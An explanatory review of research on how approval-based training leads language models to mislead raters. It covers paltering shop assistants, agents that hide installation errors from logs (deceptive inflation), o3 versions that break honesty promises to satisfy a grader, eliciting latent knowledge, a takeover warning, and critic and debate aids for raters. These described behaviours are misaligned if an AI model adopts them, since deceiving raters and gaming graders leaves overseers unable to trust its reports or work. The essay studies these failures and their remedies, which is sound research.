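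The argument about the reward model is reasonable, since raters who cannot check the source are the most likely to reward a persuasive error. But it does not justify hiding the passage from the model that answers the question, because a developer who wanted correct answers would supply the passage. The original paper also described its method as standard. A reader commenting on the first version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, noted that other papers often cite the original paper as a natural example of misalignment.

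The question-answering results are therefore mainly evidence about an unusual case, in which the model usually lacks the facts and the reward cannot penalise it for inventing them. The programming results are more reliable because most of the problem descriptions were complete.

### Other evidence on persuasion

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then used GPT-4o to look for misleading content. They report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing for one model, whose rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of sales pitches, or from about 23 to 27 in a test set of 1,024. People preferred this model's pitches to the original model's 56% of the time. So few additional misleading pitches cannot explain a preference of that size, so most of the improvement must have come from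 something else.

The changes for social media posts were larger but inconsistent. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other.

A larger experiment used changes in people's beliefs as the reward. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. In some conditions, a reward model trained on earlier conversations chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. For open models, this moved people's opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. It also led the models to make more factual claims. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This suggests that selecting replies that convince people can favour less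 accurate ones, even when they are full of apparent facts, although here the models were told to persuade and the effect was not an accidental result of seeking approval.

Explanations can also make an answer more convincing, though this is not necessarily harmful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct ones and about 53% of the wrong ones (calculated from the published figures). Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 75% of the correct ones and 58% of the wrong ones. With R1's full reasoning, the figures were 76% and 55%.

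In a study by Palod and colleagues, such explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and acceptance of wrong ones by only 2 to 5. The smaller rise could easily be chance, since there were only roughly 100 verdicts on wrong answers in each group. Palod and colleagues conclude that the explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The study did not compare models before and after training, so it cannot show where the persuasiveness came from.

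### Indifference to truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a broader problem than the acceptance of wrong answers. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to say the opposite, a bullshitter says whatever works, whether or not it is true.

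To measure indifference in a model, they compare what it tells the user with the answer it gives to a direct multiple-choice question:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement in the multiple-choice question and whether it tells the user that the statement is true (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose a model gives 50 products the same high probability of having some feature, and another 50 the same low probability. If it tells customers that only the first 50 have the feature, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it says so for 45 of the first group and 40 of the second, r is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. The index would also be 0 if the model said that only the second 50 had the feature, so a low score does not guarantee honesty.

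In the main experiment, a customer in a simulated shop asks which of three products has a feature they need. The assistant can see a table of features, but the customer can see only the prices. Liang and colleagues used versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 that they had trained for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025). The training used judgements of which of two conversations left the customer more satisfied, made before the customer found out whether the product was suitable.

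After this training, the Llama 3 model claimed that a product had the feature in 68% of cases where the table showed it did not, up from 12%, and in 85% of cases where the table lacked that information, up from 21%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.29. The model's multiple-choice answers changed less than its claims to customers, which suggests that the training did more than make it confuse the products.

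Liang and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for four kinds of misleading language in the shop and in two other benchmarks. BullshitEval contains 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant gives advice or recommends a product or service. Political Neutrality covers political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories. The table gives the increases after training, apparently in percentage points.

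| Kind of language | Meaning | Shop | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent text with no substance | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

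In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the model correctly identified the two vacuums with HEPA filters and which of them was cheaper. After training, it recommended a third, cheaper vacuum that "may meet your requirement", although the table did not specify its filter. The answer praised the price without mentioning the missing information.

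Paltering also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues scored each outcome at −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards.

### What the shop can and cannot show

The verdicts used for this training in *RLHS* came from Llama 3.1 70B, which played the customer and chose the better conversation. Language models can be poor substitutes for people as judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studies how explanations sway model judges towards wrong answers, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that LLM evaluators favoured sycophantic responses about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A human customer who could not see the features would probably also prefer a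 confident "yes" to an admission of ignorance, but perhaps by a smaller margin.

The shop also makes misleading answers unusually rewarding, because the customer cannot check the claim and rates the answer before the product arrives. The increases were much smaller in the other two benchmarks. Many BullshitEval prompts also give the model a reason to mislead, such as telling it to sell a used car whose engine misfires.

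The grading adds further uncertainty. In a study with 1,200 people, agreement on whether a response contained each kind of language was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The o3-mini judge matched the majority on 70–90% of the examples. In a second study, people accepted 89–96% of the judge's verdicts, but they had read its reasoning first, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge probably influenced them. The criteria for weasel words include "might" and "could", which an honest assistant also needs when it is unsure, so an increase of four or five points on such a measure is hard to interpret. The false claims about product features are stronger evidence, since the judge only had to identify what the assistant had said and compare it with a table.

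### Misleading without meaning to

When people say a model has learned to deceive, they may mean only that its output misleads readers. They may also mean that training caused this, or that the model intends it. These claims need different evidence.

Wen and colleagues have direct evidence that a model's output can mislead, because real evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers. This claim does not depend on why the model wrote them, since an unintentional error can mislead a reader just as well as a deliberate one.

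These experiments also provide good evidence that training caused the change. The researchers compared the same models before and after reinforcement learning, and Wen and colleagues' models misled people less when they were rewarded for correctness. The evidence that approval training has this effect in commercial products is weaker. The models were small, and the rewards either left out facts that a careful developer would have supplied or came from simulated customers. Large developers also combine approval with other signals, and nobody has published a comparable before-and-after test of their systems.

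None of these results shows that a model intended to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", meaning unintended by the developers. Liang and colleagues treat a model as an agent whose "effective intent" is whatever outcome it prioritises. By this definition, a model trained for approval may have the effective intent of pleasing customers, but it need not aim to give them false beliefs.

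A simpler explanation is that the model learned a habit. If a confident "yes" scores well whether or not it is true, training will make the model say "yes" more often, even if the model has no plan and doesn't represent what the customer believes. The gap between the model's multiple-choice answers and its claims suggests that it had information it failed to pass on. This is evidence against ignorance, but it is consistent with a learned habit.

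Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than chance on their own model. Perhaps there was no deliberate deception to find, or perhaps the method could not recognise it in this form.

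A better test of intent would be to change the information a model has about its reader. A model that aimed to deceive should mislead people more when that information suggests they can't check its answers, and should try another way to mislead them when the first stops working. Williams and colleagues' chatbots showed some of this behaviour with simulated users, encouraging harmful choices mainly in those who would reward it. But training had rewarded that behaviour with those users, so habit could also explain it. Giving raters the missing facts should weaken a habit that depended on their ignorance, but a model with a lasting aim to deceive might then mislead them about something else they can't check.

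## What follows when the rater sees only part of the picture

Raters often have less information than the model. When a chatbot searches the web before answering, the user who clicks thumbs-up may never see the pages it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases, training on rater approval can favour misleading the rater over every other strategy, even assuming unlimited comparisons and raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

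### Judging by a belief

In the theory, an agent produces a sequence of events s, which has a real value G(s) to the rater. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log, and several different sequences can produce the same observation. B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to each sequence after seeing o. The rater then judges the observation by its apparent value, the average of G over everything that might have happened:

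G_obs(o) = sum over s of B(s | o) · G(s)

P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = σ(G_obs(o₁) − G_obs(o₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with apparent value in place of the score, so a reward model fitted to enough of these verdicts learns the apparent value, and the policy learns to maximise it. With the simulated robot hand, the observation was the camera image, and raters wrongly believed that it showed a grasp.

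### Hiding an error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with ordinary logging, or try with an extra instruction that discards error messages. That instruction keeps a failed installation out of the log but not a successful one. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the failure.

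The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA a further 10. A failed attempt costs 5 points, and hiding it costs another 1, because the rater would object if they knew. The totals are 1 for stopping, 11 for success, −4 for an open failure and −5 for a hidden one. Let q be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. The apparent value of such a log is:

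(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−5) = 1 − 6q

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An open attempt is worth 3.5 on average (half of 11 plus half of −4), and it looks worth 3.5 because the log is complete. An attempt that hides errors is really worth 3 but looks worth 6 − 3q, where q is the rater's suspicion. If q is 50%, it looks worth 4.5, so training selects the policy that hides errors.

The two policies differ only when the installation fails. Hiding the failure then looks better if 1 − 6q is greater than −4, meaning the rater's suspicion q is below 5/6, or about 83%. If raters objected to concealment more strongly and deducted 5 extra points for it instead of 1, a suspicion of just over 50% would be enough to prevent it.

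The table gives each policy's real and apparent value, including in a case where CUDA is unlikely to install and the agent should stop.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Rater's suspicion | Stop (real / apparent) | Attempt openly (real / apparent) | Attempt and hide errors (real / apparent) | Best policy | Policy training selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 / −2 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3 / 4.5 | Attempt openly | Hide errors |
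| 50% | 90% | 1 / −4.4 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3 / 3.3 | Attempt openly | Attempt openly |
| 10% | 50% | 1 / −2 | −2.5 / −2.5 | −3.4 / −0.7 | Stop | Hide errors |
| 10% | 90% | 1 / −4.4 | −2.5 / −2.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 | Stop | Attempt openly |

A suspicious rater solves the problem when the installation is worth attempting, but not when it isn't. An agent that stops before the installation leaves a log that doesn't mention CUDA. An agent that tries and hides any errors leaves either the same log or one that shows a success, so on average it looks better than the agent that stops. Training therefore never selects stopping, whatever the rater believes. The agent learns to hide its failures if the rater is trusting, and to openly attempt an installation that will probably fail if the rater is suspicious, because stopping would look like hiding a failure.

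The effect doesn't depend on perfect optimisation. In the first case in the table, suppose the agent initially hides errors in 1% of its attempts. Hiding looks 1 point better, so training at β = 0.125 multiplies the odds of hiding by e^8, or about 3,000. The agent then hides errors in 97% of its attempts.

The problem would disappear if the rater always knew exactly how the agent behaved, because the rater's estimates would be right on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. In their simulation of the example, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to logging them at the level of suspicion the theory predicts. The simulation used an artificial rater and no language model, so it confirms the calculation but doesn't show how real raters read logs.

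### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe these failures in general, Lang and colleagues measure how far the rater's estimate is from the truth. A policy's overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which apparent value exceeds real value, counting zero where it doesn't. Its underestimation error, E⁻, is the same for cases where real value exceeds apparent value. Let J be the policy's average real value and J_obs its average apparent value. They then compare a policy with some reference policy:

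- Deceptive inflation means that E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than under the reference policy. The rater overestimates the agent more, and the agent looks better.
- Overjustification means that E⁻ and J are both lower than under the reference policy. The rater underestimates the agent less, but the agent does worse work.

In the first row of the table, hiding errors is deceptive inflation. Compared with an open attempt, it raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5 and apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5. In the last row, the open attempt is overjustification because it reduces E⁻ from 5.4 to 0 but lowers real value from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan next steps.

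Their main theorem applies when each state of the world always produces the same observation. In that case, a policy that is best only by apparent value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best only by real value.

This follows from the identity J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻, which holds for any policy. The policy that training selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

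The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't show how often training goes wrong or by how much. It applies whether or not the model intends to mislead. It is more useful as a guide for evaluators, who should look for concealment and also for displays of good work that detract from the work itself. A chatbot that pads its answer with references to reassure the reader may be making such a display. Lang and colleagues show that the result also covers direct preference optimisation.

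In a second example, no level of trust leads to the best policy. The agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and can then try to install NumPy, worth another 5. The attempt succeeds half the time, and a failure loses 1 point and appears in the log. By default, a success leaves no message. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove it succeeded, but this loses 1 point because the rater dislikes reading the long log. Trying to install NumPy with default logging is the best policy, with an average value of 3, compared with 2.5 for detailed logging and 1 for stopping after Python.

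When the log has no message about NumPy, the rater has to guess whether NumPy installed silently. The agent can always produce such a log by stopping without trying the install. A default attempt produces one only half the time and shows an error otherwise, so it never looks better to the rater than stopping. Training selects stopping if the rater thinks a silent success is more than 30% likely, and detailed logging if the rater thinks it is less likely than that. A rater who thinks it is 90% likely values stopping at 5.5 points, when it is really worth 1.

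### When verdicts don't determine the reward

A developer who knew what raters believed could try to correct for it, by looking for real values that would explain the verdicts given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers the real values only up to a constant and a second term, G′:

recovered value = G + G′ + constant

The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but G′ can. G′ can be any set of changes to the rewards that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. Such changes leave all the rater's verdicts the same, so no amount of feedback can rule them out. Lang and colleagues call the set of possible G′ the ambiguity.

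The CUDA example has this problem because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. If a learning system adds 4 points to success with error messages turned off and subtracts 4 from success with ordinary logging, the average value of a successful log stays the same, so the new values fit the rater's verdicts just as well. But if installation succeeds half the time, hiding errors averages 5 points under the new values and ordinary logging averages only 1.5. A system with a perfect model of the rater could therefore still learn to hide errors.

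In the NumPy example, the developer can resolve the ambiguity. Unambiguous logs are enough to learn that doing nothing is worth 0, that a failed NumPy attempt without Python is worth −1, and that Python followed by a failed NumPy attempt is worth 0. Python alone must therefore be worth 1. If the rater puts the chance of a silent success at 90%, a log with no mention of NumPy has an apparent value of 5.5. The value x of a silent success must then satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · x = 5.5, which gives the correct value, x = 6, even though the rater never sees a silent success.

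Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four versions of these examples where ordinary training chose the wrong policy, and it found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, since the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered values.

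Finding out what raters believe is difficult in practice. Lang and colleagues gave the learning system the simulated rater's exact beliefs, but real raters differ from one another, and nobody forms a belief about every state of a computer. Raters' beliefs can also change easily. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) primed human raters to change their beliefs about an agent's abilities, and the raters' preferences changed significantly.

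A rater's beliefs about an agent's ability matter because a plan that suits a skilled agent can be bad for a clumsy one. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. In a simpler case, a risky move leads to a position where the agent wins 10 points if it then chooses correctly and loses 10 if it doesn't. A rater who assumes perfect play prefers this move to a safe one worth nothing. But if the trained agent will choose correctly only 40% of the time, the risky move loses 2 points on average. The rater can therefore give a harmful judgement even after seeing everything the agent has done. Telling raters accurately what the agent can do might partly solve this problem.

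### Predicting the rater or reporting the truth

A rater who cannot see everything could ask the model what happened. This works only if the answer reflects the model's own information rather than what the rater would conclude from the visible evidence. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine whether training can ensure this.

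"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault with a diamond inside and an AI system that operates its defences. One part of the system, called the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecasts and say which look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such forecasts. Some actions are too complicated for people to follow, and a few of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the forecast would look fine. But to predict that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with it, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

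The proposed solution is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It has access to the predictor's internal state. People supply the training answers, but only for simple situations where they are confident about what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. The human simulator answers with its prediction of what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

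If people label every training example correctly, both reporters get a perfect score, so training does not favor either one. They give different answers only when something has happened that people cannot detect, which is when an honest answer matters most.

Predictable mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, so raters' shared misconceptions are more dangerous here than their carelessness. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get 20 wrong because a certain camera angle fools them. The direct translator matches 980 labels, while the human simulator can match all 1,000. If the 20 mistakes were random slips, neither reporter could predict them, and the human simulator would have no advantage.

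The report tests each possible remedy by looking for a case that defeats it. For example, one remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the result. A reporter that imitates the watcher would fail to match those labels. But a reporter that reasons as a very thorough person would, checking every trick the operator could have thought of, would still match them and miss only tricks that depend on knowledge no person has.

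The Alignment Research Center later ran a competition for further ideas. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator responds only to what a person would see. The center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without being any more honest.

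Honest answers may still be easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that the most natural way for a model to answer a question is to translate what it already understands. The human simulator has to do extra work because it needs a model of how people reason from evidence. The amount of extra work depends on the case, and the Alignment Research Center's objection is strongest where simulating a person is much simpler than translating. The center's report also looks for strategies that work in the worst case, so even an unlikely counterexample counts, and the report doesn't estimate how likely a human simulator is.

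Language models also learn most of what they know before any rater is involved. A model trained on text about infant botulism has a basis for a truthful answer about honey, and approval training under a KL penalty may only need to make that answer more common. But the training text also contains plenty of information about how people are fooled, which a model could use to become a human simulator.

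The results so far don't show which kind of reporter approval training produces. InstructGPT became more accurate on tasks where raters could check the source, but either kind would do well on those tasks. The simulated shop assistant made claims to customers that differed from its own multiple-choice answers. This looks more like a human simulator, but habit would explain it equally well. A clearer test would use questions that raters predictably get wrong and for which the model demonstrably has the right information. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, but in 2024 Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

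### Models that side with the grader

A human simulator has to distinguish what its judge will accept from what is true. Recent work on reward-seeking provides some evidence that models can make a related distinction, between what earns a reward and what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader here is an automated process that scores outputs. It can be a reward model trained on human verdicts, but the experiments described a grader of the kind used with verifiable rewards, so they are not direct evidence about human raters.

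Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims to do the task well. The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model different beliefs by training each on its own set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a capable model might recognise a claim in the prompt as a test.

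They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
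|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty had a larger effect. After reading them, the model almost stopped breaking the promise, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred a finished task. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

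The trend varied between tests, and the saved versions lacked the safety training that a released model would have. Højmark and colleagues point out that in ordinary chat a model may rely on habits that satisfy users, but it may reason about graders in tasks that resemble those in its reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore more relevant to agents than to chatbots trained mainly on readers' approval.

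The effect may also depend on the training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3's developers have published versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This was a small course project, so it doesn't overturn the original result, but it suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

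### Why reward-seeking might spread

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its reward advantage over the alternatives to predict how far it will spread. The behaviour's log-odds change in proportion to that advantage, much as they do in the exact solution for KL-penalised training. The developers compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs. They used the predictions to design filters and reward changes that discouraged rigid templates and unnecessary formatting.

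Reward-seeking is probably rare at first, but it works on almost any task. Suppose it starts out 1,000 times rarer than a habit that works on only one kind of task, and each of 1,000 training updates raises the relative weight of the strategies it rewards by 1%. If all the updates come from that kind of task, both strategies gain equally and reward-seeking remains 1,000 times rarer. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such habit is strengthened by only 10 updates, while reward-seeking is strengthened by all 1,000 and ends up about 19 times as common as any one of these habits.

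The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model, in which more varied training can compensate for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition framework also predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Differences in training variety might help explain why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results, but nobody has shown that they were the cause.

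This reasoning applies whether the reward comes from a person, a reward model or a test suite. Reward-seeking might get more reward from human raters, because their mistakes are often predictable, but it might also be harder to learn, because raters disagree and the model seldom has information about who will judge its answer.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led both the 2017 experiments and the 2021 report, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he began by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, says the underlying worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. Christiano also said that systems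 already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

His warning applies to graders in general, so a developer could not avoid the problem just by replacing human raters with automatic checks. The o3 results support the claim about evaluators. The forecast of a takeover assumes much more, including that systems will pursue such goals outside training and will be capable enough to defeat attempts to stop them. The experiments on approval training don't test either of these two assumptions.

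In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that better graders and fixes for reward hacking would be useful for the next few generations of models. But he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

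## Giving the rater help, time or hindsight

Many of the errors that training magnifies begin with a rater who could not check the answer. Developers can still train on human judgements but try to make them more accurate by showing the rater another model's objections, collecting the judgement after the advice has taken effect, or paying better-qualified people to spend longer. These remedies often work, but most of them also make new kinds of mistakes possible.

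### Critiques written by a model

Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting. People then listed as many faults in each summary as they could, some working alone and others with eight critiques from the model.

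Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults. Most of the extra faults were minor, and a rater who sees eight suggestions might accept some bad ones. To check for this, the researchers had people write summaries with a hidden flaw. Raters found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The summary writers judged 73% of the unaided raters' critiques valid, and 71% of the assisted raters'. With help, valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

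OpenAI later applied the idea to computer code, training a model called CriticGPT by RLHF (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). A contractor inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written and recorded what the bug was. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the program, knowing at least one fault that a good critique should mention, so the ranking depended less on how convincing a critique sounded.

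CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of 50 minutes per review. When ChatGPT had made the errors itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques were more thorough than those contractors wrote alone, but had more false or trivial complaints. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they had fewer such complaints and were no more thorough.

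McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. Of these answers, 24% received a substantially lower rating, compared with 6% when contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of critiques, because the first group included only answers the critic had flagged, and some contractors may have believed a false critique.

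Invented bugs matter more as the model under review improves. In the earlier example of 100 programs, raters accepted 30 of the 40 correct programs and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Suppose a critic leads them to reject nine of those 18 wrong programs. If its invented bugs also lead them to reject nine of the 30 correct ones, or 30%, the critic causes as many mistakes as it prevents.

If the model improves until 80 of its 100 programs are correct, and the raters stay the same, they would accept 60 correct programs and six wrong ones. The critic prevents three of those mistakes, so it breaks even if it also leads raters to reject three of the 60 good programs, a false alarm rate of 5%. A critic with a 10% false alarm rate would have helped before the model improved but would do harm afterward. A developer who considers an accepted bug much worse than a rejected good program can tolerate more false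 alarms, but the limit still falls as the model improves.

### Help with checking facts

Besides pointing out faults, as a critic does, an assistant can give the rater evidence or its own verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared these kinds of help at Google DeepMind. They built a model that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses, the model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

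On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people judged 71.3% correctly and the model 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the model's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so this small improvement may be slightly overstated.

They then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the model's output for the uncertain sentences. Seeing only search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's verdict was right, and did not change it significantly where the verdict was wrong (61.5% and 64.0%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% where the model was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong, so the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

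Combining the model's confident verdicts with those of raters who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy. Practice may explain part of this, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual raters without help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Showing raters the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the model's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, reduced it.

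Over-reliance also appears in other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

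Whether such help pays depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right on a share a of questions, and help adds g points to raters' accuracy there but costs l points on the others, then:

change in accuracy = a · g − (1 − a) · l

break-even: a = l / (g + l)

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give figures for this formula. They collected verdicts from 416 raters on eight datasets, which included unsafe plans by AI agents and deception by models. Three raters voted on each question. One form of help offered up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet. The other used Gemini to split the question into smaller ones and answer most of them.

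| Help | Gain where the model is right | Loss where it is wrong | Break-even accuracy | Model's accuracy | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 7.3 points | 16.1 points | 69% | 65% | −0.8 points |
| Smaller questions | 11.5 points | 14.4 points | 56% | 63% | +2.0 points |

The break-even figures are rough, because raters did not see exactly the same answers that the researchers used to score each model, and the comparison between conditions was observational. But raters did worse with help on detailed unsafe plans, which is worrying. Their majority vote was right on 89.7% of these plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. Also, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another, even though the screen hid Sonnet's ranking.

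Help from an AI assistant can still be worthwhile when the assistant is much better at the task than the person. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. The assistant outperformed unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who had its help caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice.

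### Debate

A rater who cannot check an answer may also be unable to check a critique of it. Debate is meant to help by having two models argue for different answers while the rater decides between them. Its proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so an opponent will expose what the rater would have missed.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a debate between two models helps people answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters had the text, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. After three rounds of debate, people chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help and 78% with a "consultant", a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

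The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince. This made LLM judges more accurate when two models debated, but less accurate when one argued without an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports the same pattern with human judges. Debates were more informative with skilled human debaters than with AI debaters, but consultancy, in which one side argues alone, was less informative.

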